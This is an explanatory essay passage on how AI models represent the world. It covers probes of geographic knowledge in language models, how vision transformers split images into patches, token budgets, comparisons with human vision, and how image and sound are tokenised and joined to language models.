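Gurnee and Tegmark tested this by leaving out every place in one country while training the probe, then asking it to locate them. For each place, the error is the share of other places that the probe puts closer to the true position than the place itself, so random answers score 0.5. The error rose from 0.07 to 0.16, which is still far from random. The probe tended to put the missing country in the right direction but at the wrong spot. For historical figures, leaving out a century barely changed the error (0.115 to 0.119). Gurnee and Tegmark call these results weak evidence that the model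 has its own layout, which the probe must learn to convert into latitude and longitude. They add that the results don't rule out the model using coarser categories, such as regions that cross borders.

A map of this kind may not require an elaborate model. Gatti and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial representations without spatial computations*, point to evidence that some properties of geographical maps can be recovered from word co-occurrences alone. People mention nearby towns together, so text contains information about distance. This supports Coelho Mollo and Millière's claim that the world leaves its imprint on language. It also means that a successful probe is weak evidence that the model is sophisticated.

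### Does the model contain a world?

The psychologist Barenholtz, in *LLMs show that perception doesn’t reveal reality*, thinks that researchers have drawn the wrong conclusion from such probes. In his view, a language model stores no facts and no model of the world. It produces one word, takes it back as input and produces the next, and he believes that the brain works in a similar way. He questions why a brain would need an inner model, since its task is to produce useful behaviour, and sensory signals that contain enough information to reconstruct the world also contain enough to guide behaviour directly. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks's slogan that the world is its own best model. On this view, how far away a door looks is a cue for how to move to get through it.

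As an account of perception, this is close to von Uexküll, whose tick finds blood without any picture of a mammal. But it fits poorly with the probe results for language models that Barenholtz himself mentions. When Llama 2 receives only the words "Los Angeles", a probe can recover the city's coordinates with fair accuracy, even though they aren't in the input. The information must come from the weights, and it's hard to see why that shouldn't count as storing a fact. Brooks's slogan also counts against Barenholtz here. A robot can do without a map of the room because it can look at the room again, but a language model can't look at the city, so whatever it needs to know beyond the text in its window has to be inside it already.

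Barenholtz could reply that a probe finds only what the researcher has trained it to find, and that a model may represent a distinction without using it. Gurnee and Tegmark raise this point themselves. They also found single neurons whose activity follows a place's position or an event's date, and they regard basic interventions on these neurons as strong evidence that the model uses the information. The evidence that models use such information is clearer for board games. A small transformer that learns to predict legal moves in Othello from lists of moves alone encodes the state of the board, and Coelho Mollo and Millière report that models of this kind encode positions in ways that causally affect their output. The model learns to track the board because the board determines which moves can follow.

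Barenholtz's claim is more plausible if "a model of the world" means a simulation that the system can run forward and consult. Latitudes and dates are not such a simulation, and Gurnee and Tegmark say only that they are basic ingredients of one. Barenholtz is also right that usefulness shapes what a system keeps. Llama 2 places famous cities well but New York's schools and bridges badly, because knowing about the things people write about helps it predict text. Coelho Mollo and Millière suspect that a model may also track features of the world that help it predict text but don't correspond to any human concept. A probe trained on latitude would never find those features.

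## How does a vision transformer take in an image?

A model can tell from a photograph whether a cup is red if the steps between the image file and the model preserve that information. Most current image models are vision transformers. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced this design in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). They changed the text transformer as little as they could and gave it squares of an image instead of words.

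### From pixels to embeddings

A colour photograph is a grid of pixels, each consisting of three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels therefore contains 150,528 numbers. The model processes them in four steps:

1. It cuts the picture into 14 rows of 14 patches, 196 in all. Each patch measures 16 by 16 pixels and contains 16 × 16 × 3 = 768 numbers.
2. It multiplies these 768 numbers by a table of trained weights, which gives the patch's embedding.
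3. It adds a second list of numbers that depends only on the patch's place in the grid.
4. It adds the CLS token, which gathers information about the whole picture, and passes all 197 embeddings through layers of attention.

Steps 2 and 3 compute z = xE + p, where x is the patch's pixel values, E is the table of weights, and p is the list of numbers for the patch's position.

Unlike a word token, a patch has no ID number and doesn't come from a fixed vocabulary. Its embedding depends directly on its pixel values, so similar colours get similar embeddings even before training. In ViT-Base, the smallest of the three models in the paper, the embedding also has 768 numbers. That is enough to hold every pixel value in the patch, though the trained model may not use all of that capacity.

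The position lists begin as random numbers, so at first the model has no information about how the patches fit together. For example, nothing marks patch 15 as the one directly below patch 1. During training, the lists for neighbouring patches become similar, as do those for patches in the same row or column.

Attention then compares every embedding with itself and every other, producing 197 × 197 = 38,809 scores. Each layer does this several times in parallel, in units called heads. Dosovitskiy and colleagues found that even in the lowest layers some heads draw on most of the image, while others draw mainly on nearby patches. Convolutional networks, the earlier standard for images, start with small filters over adjacent pixels, so they combine information from distant parts of a picture only after many layers. This built-in focus on neighbouring pixels helps when training data are scarce.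 The convolutional networks did better with 1.3 million training images, but the transformers overtook them with 300 million.

### A letter on the border

Suppose the picture contains a small "d", 12 pixels wide, whose upright stroke takes up the last two columns. If the letter occupies columns 3 to 14, it lies inside the first patch. If it is four pixels further right, it occupies columns 7 to 18. The first patch then contains the round part, which looks like a "c", and the next contains the stroke, which looks like an "l".

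The input still includes every pixel, so it preserves the difference between "d" and "cl". But neither embedding contains the whole "d", so the model has to combine the two through attention. *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (2023) points out that shifting an image by a single pixel changes the pixels in each patch. A shift of exactly 16 pixels would move each patch over by one position without changing its contents.

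A line between two blocks of colour can fall on the border between patches, so that each patch is a plain colour and none contains an edge. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, found that models count the cells of a coloured grid less accurately when this happens. The model has to infer the edge from the difference between neighbouring patches, just as it has to infer how a word is spelled.

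Vision transformers learn which patches of the grid belong to the same object. *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025) reports a probe that can tell from two patches' embeddings, with over 90% accuracy, whether they show the same object. Removing this information made the models perform worse, so they use it. However, *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon* (2026) found that the signal weakens as the patches get further apart. At long range, the remaining signal follows the kind of object, so two separate dogs are easier to mistake for one object than a dog and a chair. The models seem to represent "these adjoining patches go together" and "these are both dog" better than "this is one particular dog".

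Smaller patches improve accuracy. In *Scaling Laws in Patchification*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one type of model to classify photographs of 224 by 224 pixels and reduced the patch size step by step. Accuracy rose from 82.6% with 16-pixel patches to 83.9% with 8-pixel patches, and to 84.6% when every pixel was its own token. They attribute the gain to information that larger patches destroy. But single-pixel tokens also give the model 256 times as many tokens to compute with (50,176 instead of 196), and one of their results suggests that the number of tokens matters too. With single-pixel tokens, the same type of model scored 80.9% on pictures of 64 by 64 pixels, which produce less than a tenth as many tokens.

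Ordinary attention would need about 65,000 times as many scores at that length, so Wang and colleagues used a design whose computation grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. Most developers use larger patches instead.

### Large pictures

Photographs and screenshots are usually much bigger than 224 pixels across. The simplest solution is to resize them all. *Contextual inference from single objects in Vision-Language models* (2026) describes two open models. LLaVA-1.5 resizes every picture to 336 by 336 pixels and always produces 576 tokens. InternVL3.5 can instead split a large picture into tiles of 448 by 448 pixels and encode each one separately as 256 tokens. A letter on the border between two tiles then stays in two pieces until it reaches the language model.

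Other models let the number of tokens vary with the size of the image. Alibaba's Qwen-VL series began with a fixed input of 448 by 448 pixels and switched to variable resolution in its second version, according to *Not All Error Yields to Scale* (2026).

Variable resolution still has an upper limit. According to Anthropic's developer guide *Vision*, an image takes one token for each patch of 28 by 28 pixels, with partly filled patches counted as whole ones, so an image of 1000 by 1000 pixels takes 36 × 36 = 1,296 tokens. Recent Claude models accept up to 4,784 tokens per image and the others 1,568, and the software normally shrinks anything larger. A screenshot of 3840 by 2160 pixels is reduced to 2576 by 1449 for a recent model and 1456 by 819 for an older one. A letter 16 pixels tall in the original is then about 11 pixels tall in the recent model's copy and 6 in the older one's. Even an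 ordinary scan can exceed the lower limit. Anthropic's *Coordinates and bounding boxes* gives the example of an A4 page that shrinks from 1075 by 1520 pixels to 924 by 1307.

Shrinking an image does more damage than a patch border because it can remove a distinction that no later step can restore.

Token counts differ widely between models. The figures in the table below come from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's *Media resolution*, *VTCBench* (2025) for Qwen3-VL, and *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) for Gemma 3.

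| Model | Image | Tokens | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Any, resized to 896 × 896 | 256 | 4,096 patches, averaged in groups of 16 |
| Qwen3-VL | 896 × 896 | 784 | One token for 32 × 32 pixels |
| Gemini 4 | Default setting | About 1,120 | A budget that the developer can set between 280 and 2,240 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1024 × 1024 | 1,229 | 1,024 patches of 32 × 32 pixels, times a billing factor of 1.2 |
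| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1000 × 1000 | 1,296 | One token for 28 × 28 pixels |

More tokens don't guarantee a better answer. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tested five model families on 1,000 questions about pictures, changing the pictures' size or surroundings but not their content. Adding white space around the whole layout lowered accuracy by at most 10%, and hardly at all in models with variable resolution. Stretching the canvas in only one direction lowered it by 5 to 18%, even though the resulting strip needs fewer tokens, so the unusual shape seems to do more harm than the blank tokens. Accuracy was also lower for pictures in the top-left corner of the canvas than for pictures in the centre, although the corner position keeps the original patch borders in models that don't resize. Schild and de Melo think the models have learned a bias towards content in the middle.

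### From patches to the language model

A chatbot that accepts pictures usually has a vision transformer as its encoder and a separate language model that writes the answer. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes connecting the two with a small network called the merger, which combines the embeddings of four adjoining patches into one embedding of the same length as the language model's word embeddings. The resulting image tokens join the user's words in a single sequence, and attention mixes information from both. Each image token also has a row and column position.

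The system also takes embeddings from three depths of the encoder and adds them to the image tokens in the first three layers of the language model. This preserves detail that the encoder's last layer might have lost.

The Qwen team first trained only the merger and left the other two parts unchanged. The merger therefore had to learn to produce embeddings that the language model, trained on text, could already use. The team then trained all three parts together on about a trillion tokens of pictures and text.

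### Patches that stop describing the picture

An embedding may no longer describe the part of the picture that matches its position in the grid. In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) studied DINOv2, a Meta vision transformer trained on unlabelled images. In its largest version, about 2% of the patch embeddings were roughly ten times as large as the rest. These outliers appeared around the middle layers, mostly in plain areas such as background, where a patch looks much like its neighbours.

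Darcet and colleagues used probes to test what the outliers contained. A probe identified a patch's position 41.7% of the time from a normal embedding and 22.8% of the time from an outlier. Outliers were also worse for reconstructing the patch's pixels, but they contained far more information about the picture as a whole. A classifier given one normal embedding from a photograph of an aircraft named the type correctly 17.1% of the time, while one given an outlier did so 79.1% of the time.

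Their explanation is that the model learns which patches are redundant and reuses their embeddings to store information about the entire image. As a result, a faint mark on a blank wall may be present in the input but missing from the embedding for that part of the wall.

Darcet and colleagues gave the model somewhere else to store this information by adding a few extra embeddings, called registers, which belong to no patch and which the model discards at the end. The outliers disappeared in models trained with registers. DINOv2's score for labelling each region of a picture rose from 46.6 to 47.9, and the score of a method that uses its embeddings to locate objects rose from 35.3 to 55.4 on one set of photographs. With another model, OpenCLIP, the same method's score fell from 38.8 to 37.1.

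Using registers may not require retraining. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traces the unusually large embeddings to a small number of neurons and shows that registers can work in a model that has already been trained. But *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers* (2026) found that even without those embeddings, models still too often treat background patches as the most relevant. It suggests that a model trained only on labels for whole images can spread information about an object into its background without being penalized in training.

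### The same scene through a human eye

In the human eye, the lens focuses light on the retina, where cone cells respond to it. The cones are densest in the fovea, a small area near the centre. Other cells pool their signals and send them along the optic nerve to a relay in the middle of the brain, then to the visual cortex at the back. Neighbouring cells in the cortex respond to overlapping parts of the scene, so there is no sharp border like the one that split the "d".

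A vision transformer with equal patches has the same resolution in the corners of a picture as in the middle, whereas human vision loses sharpness quickly away from the fovea. *Resolution limit of the eye* (Ashraf, Chapiro and Mantiuk, 2025) measured this loss in 18 people, using a screen that slid towards and away from them. When they looked straight at a black-and-white pattern, they could make out detail up to 94 pixels per degree of the visual field. That limit was 2.3 times lower at 10 degrees from the centre and about 22 pixels per degree at 20 degrees. For coloured patterns, the limit was almost five times lower at 10 degrees than at the centre.

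The fovea covers only about one degree, the width of a fingernail at arm's length, while each eye takes in about 160 degrees from side to side, according to *On the Recent Advances in the Theory of Vision*. Yet the whole scene seems sharp to people. *Sensor and Display Human Factors Based Design Constraints* estimates that a camera would need about 24,000 by 14,400 pixels to be that sharp everywhere. With patches of 32 by 32 pixels, such a picture would need 337,500 of them, more than eleven times the maximum OpenAI allows for an image.

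The eye manages with less because it moves. It jumps to a new point about three times a second, guided partly by what the person is trying to find out. Each movement changes what the person sees next, which makes this a functional circle. The eye also makes tiny movements between jumps. *Sub-cone visual resolution by active, adaptive sampling in the human foveola* reports that people can see finer detail than the spacing of their cones should allow, and attributes this to active sampling. A vision transformer on its own receives a picture that someone else has framed, and is a passive observer in Ay and Löhr's terms.

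The retina also works continuously. A vision transformer receives a still picture, and for video a system selects a series of frames. If a light flashes between two selected frames, the flash doesn't appear in the input. Qwen3-VL receives the time as text, such as "3.0 seconds", before each group of frames.

Finally, many nerve fibres run backwards from later visual areas to earlier ones, so what a person expects or looks for can affect the early stages of seeing. The layers of a vision transformer run once, in a fixed order. In Qwen3-VL, the encoder doesn't receive the user's question, so it produces the same embeddings whether the question is about the colour of a cup or the writing on it, and only the language model can treat the two cases differently.

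### What training can change

Training can't recover pixels lost when an image is shrunk, or events that happen between video frames. It also can't add connections that a network's design lacks, such as a path from later layers back to earlier ones. But training can change much of what seems to result from cutting the picture into patches. Models learn the layout of the grid and which patches belong together, and more varied examples should reduce the trouble with long strips and off-centre pictures.

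A vision transformer can learn to give the same answer when a small shift in the image changes where the patch borders fall, but changes to its design can make this more reliable. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) presents a redesigned vision transformer whose answers stay the same about 99% of the time when the image shifts by a fraction of a pixel and whatever leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge. It also handles ordinary shifts better than similar models, but it needs more computation.

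A vision transformer doesn't have to represent every part of an image at the same resolution either. *Accelerating Vision Transformers with Adaptive Patch Sizes* (2025) uses patches of up to 64 by 64 pixels for plain areas and smaller ones for detail. The choice of patch size doesn't depend on the user's question, so a plain pink wall gets large patches even if the user asks about the wall. The method also uses many small patches for busy textures that don't matter. The system in *Learning Hierarchical Patch Splitting Policies for Faster Vision Transformers* (2026) learns where to put small patches and concentrates them around objects.

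This makes the input uneven, as in the eye, but it can't add detail that the picture lacks. To get that detail, the system needs a way to act. The closest that current systems come to moving an eye is through software that lets a model request an enlarged section of the original image, which can restore letters that shrinking had blurred.

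## How does what vision models see differ from what people see?

Enlarging part of an image helps a model only if the model uses the extra detail. Experiments that compare models with people often find that models don't use it, and the three tests from the cup example (carried, represented, used) help show where the failure occurs. Most of the models below are vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model.

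### Texture and shape

People recognise objects mainly by their overall shape. According to *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* (2025), Geirhos and colleagues showed that convolutional networks relied more on texture. A typical test picture has the outline of a cat and the skin of an elephant. When shape and texture conflict like this, ResNet-50, a standard network, classifies by texture 70 to 80% of the time, according to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025).

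The picture contains both shape and texture cues, and the test shows only which has more influence on the answer. Geirhos and colleagues also trained networks on images whose textures they had randomised. These networks were more accurate on corrupted images and relied more on shape, so their design had not prevented them from using it. Texture had apparently been enough to classify ordinary photographs.

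The difference from people may also be smaller than it looked. The usual score is the number of shape answers divided by the number of answers that match either cue. A network that named the shape in 8% of pictures, the texture in 2% and something else in the rest would score 0.8 for shape, although it rarely recognised one. Another problem, *Visual Anagrams* points out, is that the misleading texture also covers the background. Removing it from the background raised ordinary networks' shape scores as much as training on altered textures did, without any change to the networks.

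*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) reports that ResNet-50's reliance on texture is 0.77 with the conflicting pictures but 0.49 with a revised set, and the title of a 2025 paper, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, rejects the original claim. *Promoting Shape Bias in CNNs* says that vision transformers, a newer design, prioritize overall shape because of the attention between patches. That is plausible, since attention can combine distant parts of an outline from the first layer on, but any comparison that relies on the old score shares its weaknesses.

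### Photographs that an encoder confuses

Many vision-language models use CLIP, an OpenAI encoder trained to match pictures with their captions. This training does little to teach it to distinguish two photographs that would have the same caption, such as a dog facing left and the same dog facing right.

Tong, Liu and colleagues searched for such blind spots in *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024). They collected pairs of photographs with similar CLIP embeddings but different embeddings in DINOv2, the encoder trained on unlabelled images. For each pair, they wrote a question about the visible difference and asked chatbots to answer it for both photographs. A chatbot scored only if both answers were correct, so one that gave the same answer twice did not score. All the chatbots tested, including GPT-4V, struggled with these simple questions.

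This is weaker evidence of a failure in the encoder than it seems. The embeddings barely represent a difference that is present in the pixels, but the search compared only one embedding for each whole photograph. A language model typically receives an embedding for every patch, and two photographs with similar whole-image embeddings can still have different patch embeddings.

In *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025) studied three models with CLIP encoders and found that the encoder supplied information about objects in a form the language model could readily use. When they restricted attention so that the image embeddings contained less context, the language model largely made up for the loss. Whether a model answers correctly therefore doesn't reliably show how good its encoder is.

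### Lines, circles and letters

In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3 Sonnet and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on drawings of simple shapes, to avoid the complexity of photographs. They expected people to solve the tasks in this test, called BlindTest, perfectly.

| Task | Guessing | Average of four models | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
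| Count the crossings of two lines (0, 1 or 2) | 33% | 57% | 75% |
| Say whether two circles touch or overlap | 50% | 87% | 94% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 6% | 79% | 88% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20% | 39% | 66% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20% | 31% | 78% |
| Count nested squares | 25% | 75% | 92% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 5% | 47% | 74% |
| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33% | 49% | 58% |

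Most errors occurred where shapes were close together. When Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues moved the circles apart, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting them rose from 66% to 100%, which suggests that it understood the question. When asked which letter was circled, models often named a neighbouring one.

A vision model can miss details that its encoder captures. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained probes on the encoders of two small open models, Phi-3.5 and LLaVA-OneVision, for the two-circle and line-crossing tasks. The probes were right at least 99.47% of the time. The complete models got 73% and 84% on the circles, and only 33% and 38% on the lines, where guessing would give 33%. Probes did just as well on the embeddings after they were converted into the language model's format.

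Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues suggest that models fail because the encoder processes the picture without the question. Their own probes count against this, because the encoders kept the necessary detail without receiving the question. The language model seems to matter more. Two versions of LLaVA-OneVision have the same encoder, but the one with the larger language model was much better at naming the circled letter.

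The comparison favours the probes, though, because the circle probe was trained on 8,880 examples of a single question, while the complete model had no such training. The result shows that the information was there, but not whether it was in a form that a general-purpose model could have been expected to use.

Two of the results suggest that words and familiar images influence the models' answers. Putting a word in each cell of an empty grid raised GPT-4o's accuracy at counting rows and columns from 26% to 53%. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted a set of more than five circles, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time, which Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues attribute to the five rings of the Olympic logo.

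These scores are from 2024, and developers have replaced all four models since. *Visual Prompt Discovery via Semantic Exploration* (2026) still uses BlindTest to test geometric perception, but that is little evidence of how the strongest current models would do on it.

### Answers from memory

In *Vision Language Models are Biased*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2025) directly tested the influence of familiar images. They added a leg to pictures of 91 animals and a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo, and made similar changes to flags, chessboards and other well-known things. They then asked five models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, to count the legs or stripes.

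The models answered every question about the unaltered pictures correctly. On the altered ones, their accuracy averaged 17% across all seven kinds of picture and 2% on animals. About 76% of their answers were the ones that would normally be right, such as four legs for a puma. People working under a time limit scored between about 45% and 96%, so the changes were not obvious to everyone, but even the lowest of these scores was well above the models' average.

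A probe on the encoders of vision-language models gave the correct number of legs 95% of the time, so the models represented the extra leg but did not use it. Writing the subject's name on the picture lowered accuracy by a further 2 to 6 points, as expected if the answer came from the language model's knowledge of the subject. *CounterCount* (2026) also traces such errors to associations that vision-language models inherit from their language models.

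Memory doesn't explain every error. When Vo and colleagues removed the backgrounds, which help a model to recognise the subject, accuracy rose to 38% and the usual answers fell to 35% of responses. The remaining 27% were other wrong answers, so the models were also bad at counting. Perfect scores on ordinary pumas don't show that a model can count, because it can get those right without counting. Models trained specifically to count averaged 36% on the altered pictures.

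More reasoning raised accuracy only up to a point, to a peak of about 40% on a subset of the questions. One model, o4-mini, could crop and enlarge the pictures with software, but did so for only 30% of the questions, and its accuracy rose by just 2 points. Vo and colleagues report similar failures in the then-new GPT-5 and Grok-4.

Vision models seem to get well-known optical illusions right without relying on the picture. In the Ebbinghaus illusion, two equal circles look unequal to people because of the circles around them. A model that has learned the textbook answer can correctly call them equal, but it may say the same when one really is larger. On altered illusions, the five models tested were right only 24% of the time. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (2026) likewise found that many models keep their answer when the picture changes.

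The size of an image can also determine whether a model notices something in it. Some pictures hide a large word or face in the details of a scene, and people find it by squinting or stepping back. Shrinking a picture usually removes detail that a model needs, but *SemVink* (2025) reports that vision-language models found this hidden content in a shrunken copy after missing it at high resolution. The paper's explanation is that fine background detail draws attention away from the overall pattern.

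### From the encoder to the answer

The probes in these studies needed training, which Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) mostly avoided in *Hidden in plain sight* by comparing an encoder's embeddings directly. One task was to match a dot on an animal's left leg in one photograph to one of four dots on another animal in a second photograph. The researchers chose the dot whose patch embedding was most similar to that of the first. They also gave the same question to a vision-language model built from the same encoder, with the encoder's weights unchanged. The table shows the results with DINOv2, including a control in which the vision-language model got a blank image.

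| Task | Encoder alone | Complete model | Blank image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match corresponding parts of two objects | 53.6% | 22.5% | 29.8% |
| Match a point in two photographs of one scene | 81.9% | 17.0% | 25.1% |
| Say which of two objects is closer | 88.7% | 65.3% | 59.7% |
| Match parts with the same use, such as handles | 41.1% | 15.5% | 15.4% |
| Match paintings by style | 67.5% | 53.0% | 44.6% |
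| Find the different object among 3D shapes | 59.8% | 31.5% | 31.1% |

(Only the depth task, in the third row, used a trained readout.)

The complete model did little better with the picture than without it, and sometimes did worse. It also chose each answer letter about as often in both cases, which may reflect a bias in the language model.

Fu and colleagues then looked for the cause. The same comparisons still worked on image embeddings taken from inside the language model, so the information was still there. Adjusting the prompt helped only slightly. They also retrained the encoder, the connecting network and the language model separately, changing the same number of weights in each. Retraining the language model helped most, and afterwards it attended more to the marked points. These results suggest that the language model received the information but failed to use it. *Visual Representations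 inside the Language Model* (2025) also finds that the language model refines the visual information it receives.

One weakness in this evidence is that the complete model has a harder task than the readout, because the researchers give the readout the dots' locations, while the model has to find them.

Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VLMs Need Words*, propose that models do badly when what they have to match has no name. A bicycle's pedal has a common name, for example, but the joint between two tubes of its frame doesn't. When the researchers let Qwen3-VL-8B reason in writing, it matched 65% of named parts and 48% of unnamed ones, while a direct comparison of embeddings matched 69% and 62%. The contrast was greater with drawn shapes. The model matched familiar ones, such as stars and circles, almost perfectly, but random squiggles only 57% of the time, and writing out its reasoning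 lowered that to 38%. Teaching models made-up names for the squiggles helped, and training them on the matching task itself helped even more.

Zhang (2026), in *Seen but Unsaid*, disputes part of this explanation. In the squiggle task, the correct shape is an exact copy of the original, so comparing the two regions succeeds even on the encoder's raw output, and that success is little evidence of what the language model has worked out. Zhang instead placed a probe at the position where the model produces its answer, so the probe had to rely on the same information as the model. Qwen3-VL-8B answered 41% of squiggle questions correctly (with a different answer format from Shahgir and colleagues'), and the probe got 64%. Both figures were higher for shapes with names, but the gap was almost the same, so names seem to help the model compare shapes without making it any better at reporting the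 result.

Zhang also removed or amplified the activity that the probe relied on, and the model's accuracy changed by at most 0.2 points. So for squiggles, the model had compared the shapes and represented the result, but its output didn't depend on that representation.

Real photographs showed a different failure, in which the image tokens contained information about corresponding parts of two objects but most of it never reached the answer position. Tokens from the second picture have to retrieve this information from the first through attention, and Zhang found that a small group of attention heads retrieves it (32 heads in Qwen3-VL-8B and 16 in InternVL3.5-8B). Disrupting these heads lowered accuracy on squiggles and on photographs of the same scene by 15 to 32 points. Training only these heads, which hold 0.02% of the model's weights, raised accuracy on corresponding parts by 25 to 28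 points.

Zhang's figures also show where some open models stand on two of Fu and colleagues' tasks. With four options, guessing would give 25%.

| Model | Same point in one scene | Corresponding parts of two objects |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 77% | 44% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 54% | 36% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59% | 41% |

The pictures differ from those Fu and colleagues used, so the scores aren't directly comparable, but these models clearly do better than chance at matching points in one scene. Matching parts of different objects remains hard for them.

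Other visual tasks show a similar pattern. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) tested whether models can judge a surface's slant from its texture. Probes of four models with different encoders pointed to a bottleneck between the vision and language parts of the models. Liu et al. (2026), in *Seeing but Not Believing*, improved several models' answers without training by masking the image to highlight the regions the models' deeper layers already attended to. *DepthLM* reports that training a vision-language model on text answers alone, without changing its design, let it estimate distances more than twice as accurately as the most advanced such models.

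Encoders still have limits. Fu and colleagues note that people consistently beat vision models at judging three-dimensional shape. When *Where Do Vision Language Models Fail at 3D Reasoning?* (2026) probed 14 encoders, some probes did little better than those trained on shuffled answers. As the paper notes, this doesn't prove the information was absent, because the probes averaged each image's features and may have blurred the relevant detail.

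### Which objects go together

Models and people can also differ in how they group objects that both can tell apart. In a common test, a person sees three objects and picks the odd one out. For a model, researchers find the two objects with the most similar embeddings and treat the third as the odd one out. Given a red cup, a red ball and a white teapot, someone grouping by use would pick the ball, while someone grouping by colour would pick the teapot.

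Mahner and colleagues, in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans* (2024), looked for the dimensions behind such judgments. People relied mostly on semantic dimensions, which concern what an object is, whereas the networks relied mostly on visual ones. Many of the networks' dimensions seemed easy to interpret, but closer comparison showed that they only approximated human ones. The difference may partly reflect the input, since people have also used objects such as cups, while an image network has only pictures and perhaps labels or captions.

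Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human alignment of neural network representations*, found that a vision network's size and design had essentially no effect on its agreement with human judgments, while the training data and training goal mattered much more. They then used one set of human judgments to learn a linear transformation of the networks' embeddings, which substantially improved agreement on two other sets. A linear transformation can stretch, shrink and mix the numbers in an embedding, but it can't add information. The networks must therefore have already represented many of the distinctions that people use, but with too little weight. *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024) extends this work to judgments at several levels of abstraction.

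Muttenthaler and colleagues found that the networks represented food and animals well, but not royal or sports-related objects. A crown and a throne look nothing alike, so a network would have to learn the connection from captions or from photographs that show them together.

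## Do images and sound change the concepts a model forms?

An image network can learn from captions that a crown belongs with a throne. The people who write captions know what the objects are for, so captions supply distinctions that the pixels alone hardly suggest. Images might likewise supply new distinctions to a language model, or they might only give it more things to apply its existing concepts to. This depends partly on how engineers connect the images to the model.

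### Three ways to join modalities

CLIP, the OpenAI encoder from the previous section, learns by matching. It has one network for pictures and another for text. At each training step it receives N pictures with their captions, turns each into an embedding of length 1, and computes the similarity sᵢⱼ between every picture i and every caption j. The penalty is:

L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

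The left-hand logarithm measures how well the system picks the right caption for picture i, and the right-hand one how well it picks the right picture for caption i. The number τ sets how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose there are two pairs, with these similarities:

| | "a red cup" | "a dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of the cup | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Picture of the dog | 0.5 | 0.7 |

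With τ = 0.1, each picture gives its own caption a probability of 88%. The caption "a red cup" gives the right picture 95%, but "a dog" gives the right picture only 73%, because the cup's picture is nearly as similar to that caption as the dog's is. The average penalty is 0.15, and training lowers it by raising the similarities of the matching pairs, 0.8 and 0.7, and reducing the other two.

The word "red" isn't needed here because "a cup" is enough to tell the pictures apart, but it would matter if the batch also contained a blue cup. CLIP therefore learns mainly what pictures and captions have in common. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) points out that it still does very well on many purely visual tasks.

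Engineers can also attach an image encoder to a finished language model, as the Qwen team did. Huh and colleagues cite work by Merullo and others in which a single linear map from a vision model to a language model was enough to caption pictures and answer questions about them. Since a linear map can't build new categories, the language model must already have had concepts that the pictures could fit into. If its weights stay fixed, the pictures provide a new way to reach those concepts but can't change them.

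The third design trains one model on text and images from the start. An image tokeniser turns each region of a picture into an embedding and replaces it with the nearest entry in a fixed list, called a codebook. The entry's number becomes the token. Meta's Chameleon, from 2024, works this way and predicts the next token whether it stands for a word fragment or a piece of a picture. The codebook can erase a distinction, for instance if two shades of red get the same number. But images can influence the model's concepts throughout training. To measure that influence, researchers would have to train an otherwise identical model without images, which is expensive.

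### From sound waves to tokens

A digital recording is a list of air-pressure readings, often 16,000 or 24,000 per second. Systems that only listen usually convert it into a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy the sound has at each pitch and moment. They then run an encoder over the spectrogram, much as they would over a photograph. Systems that also speak often use sound tokens.

To make sound tokens, an encoder turns each short slice of the recording into an embedding and rounds it to the nearest entry in a codebook. It then rounds the remaining error to the nearest entry in a second codebook, rounds what is left using a third, and so on. For example, if a slice has the embedding (0.9, 0.3) and the nearest entry in the first codebook is (1, 0), the remaining error is (−0.1, 0.3). If the nearest entry in the second codebook is (0, 0.25), the two tokens together represent (1, 0.25), which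 is close to the original.

EnCodec, a Meta system of this type, produces 75 slices per second of audio, or 600 tokens with eight codebooks. Someone speaking at 150 words a minute says two or three words per second, which would take only a few tokens in a transcript. Many of the extra tokens encode what a transcript leaves out, such as the speaker's voice and accent, pitch, loudness, pauses, laughter and the noise of the room.

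Tone of voice can affect meaning. "Fine" can express agreement or annoyance, and a rising pitch turns "you're leaving" into a question. If software transcribes the speech before a language model receives it, the model can recover such distinctions only from the words, the punctuation and any notes the transcriber adds. A transcript also adds distinctions that the sound lacks, because the transcriber has to choose between words that sound the same, such as "two" and "too".

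What sound tokens preserve depends on how the tokeniser was trained. A tokeniser trained to reproduce recordings has to keep the speaker's voice, while one trained to group speech sounds may keep the words but lose most of what identifies the speaker. Two models that accept speech can therefore differ in whether they can distinguish a calm speaker from an angry one.

### Shared neurons and separate regions

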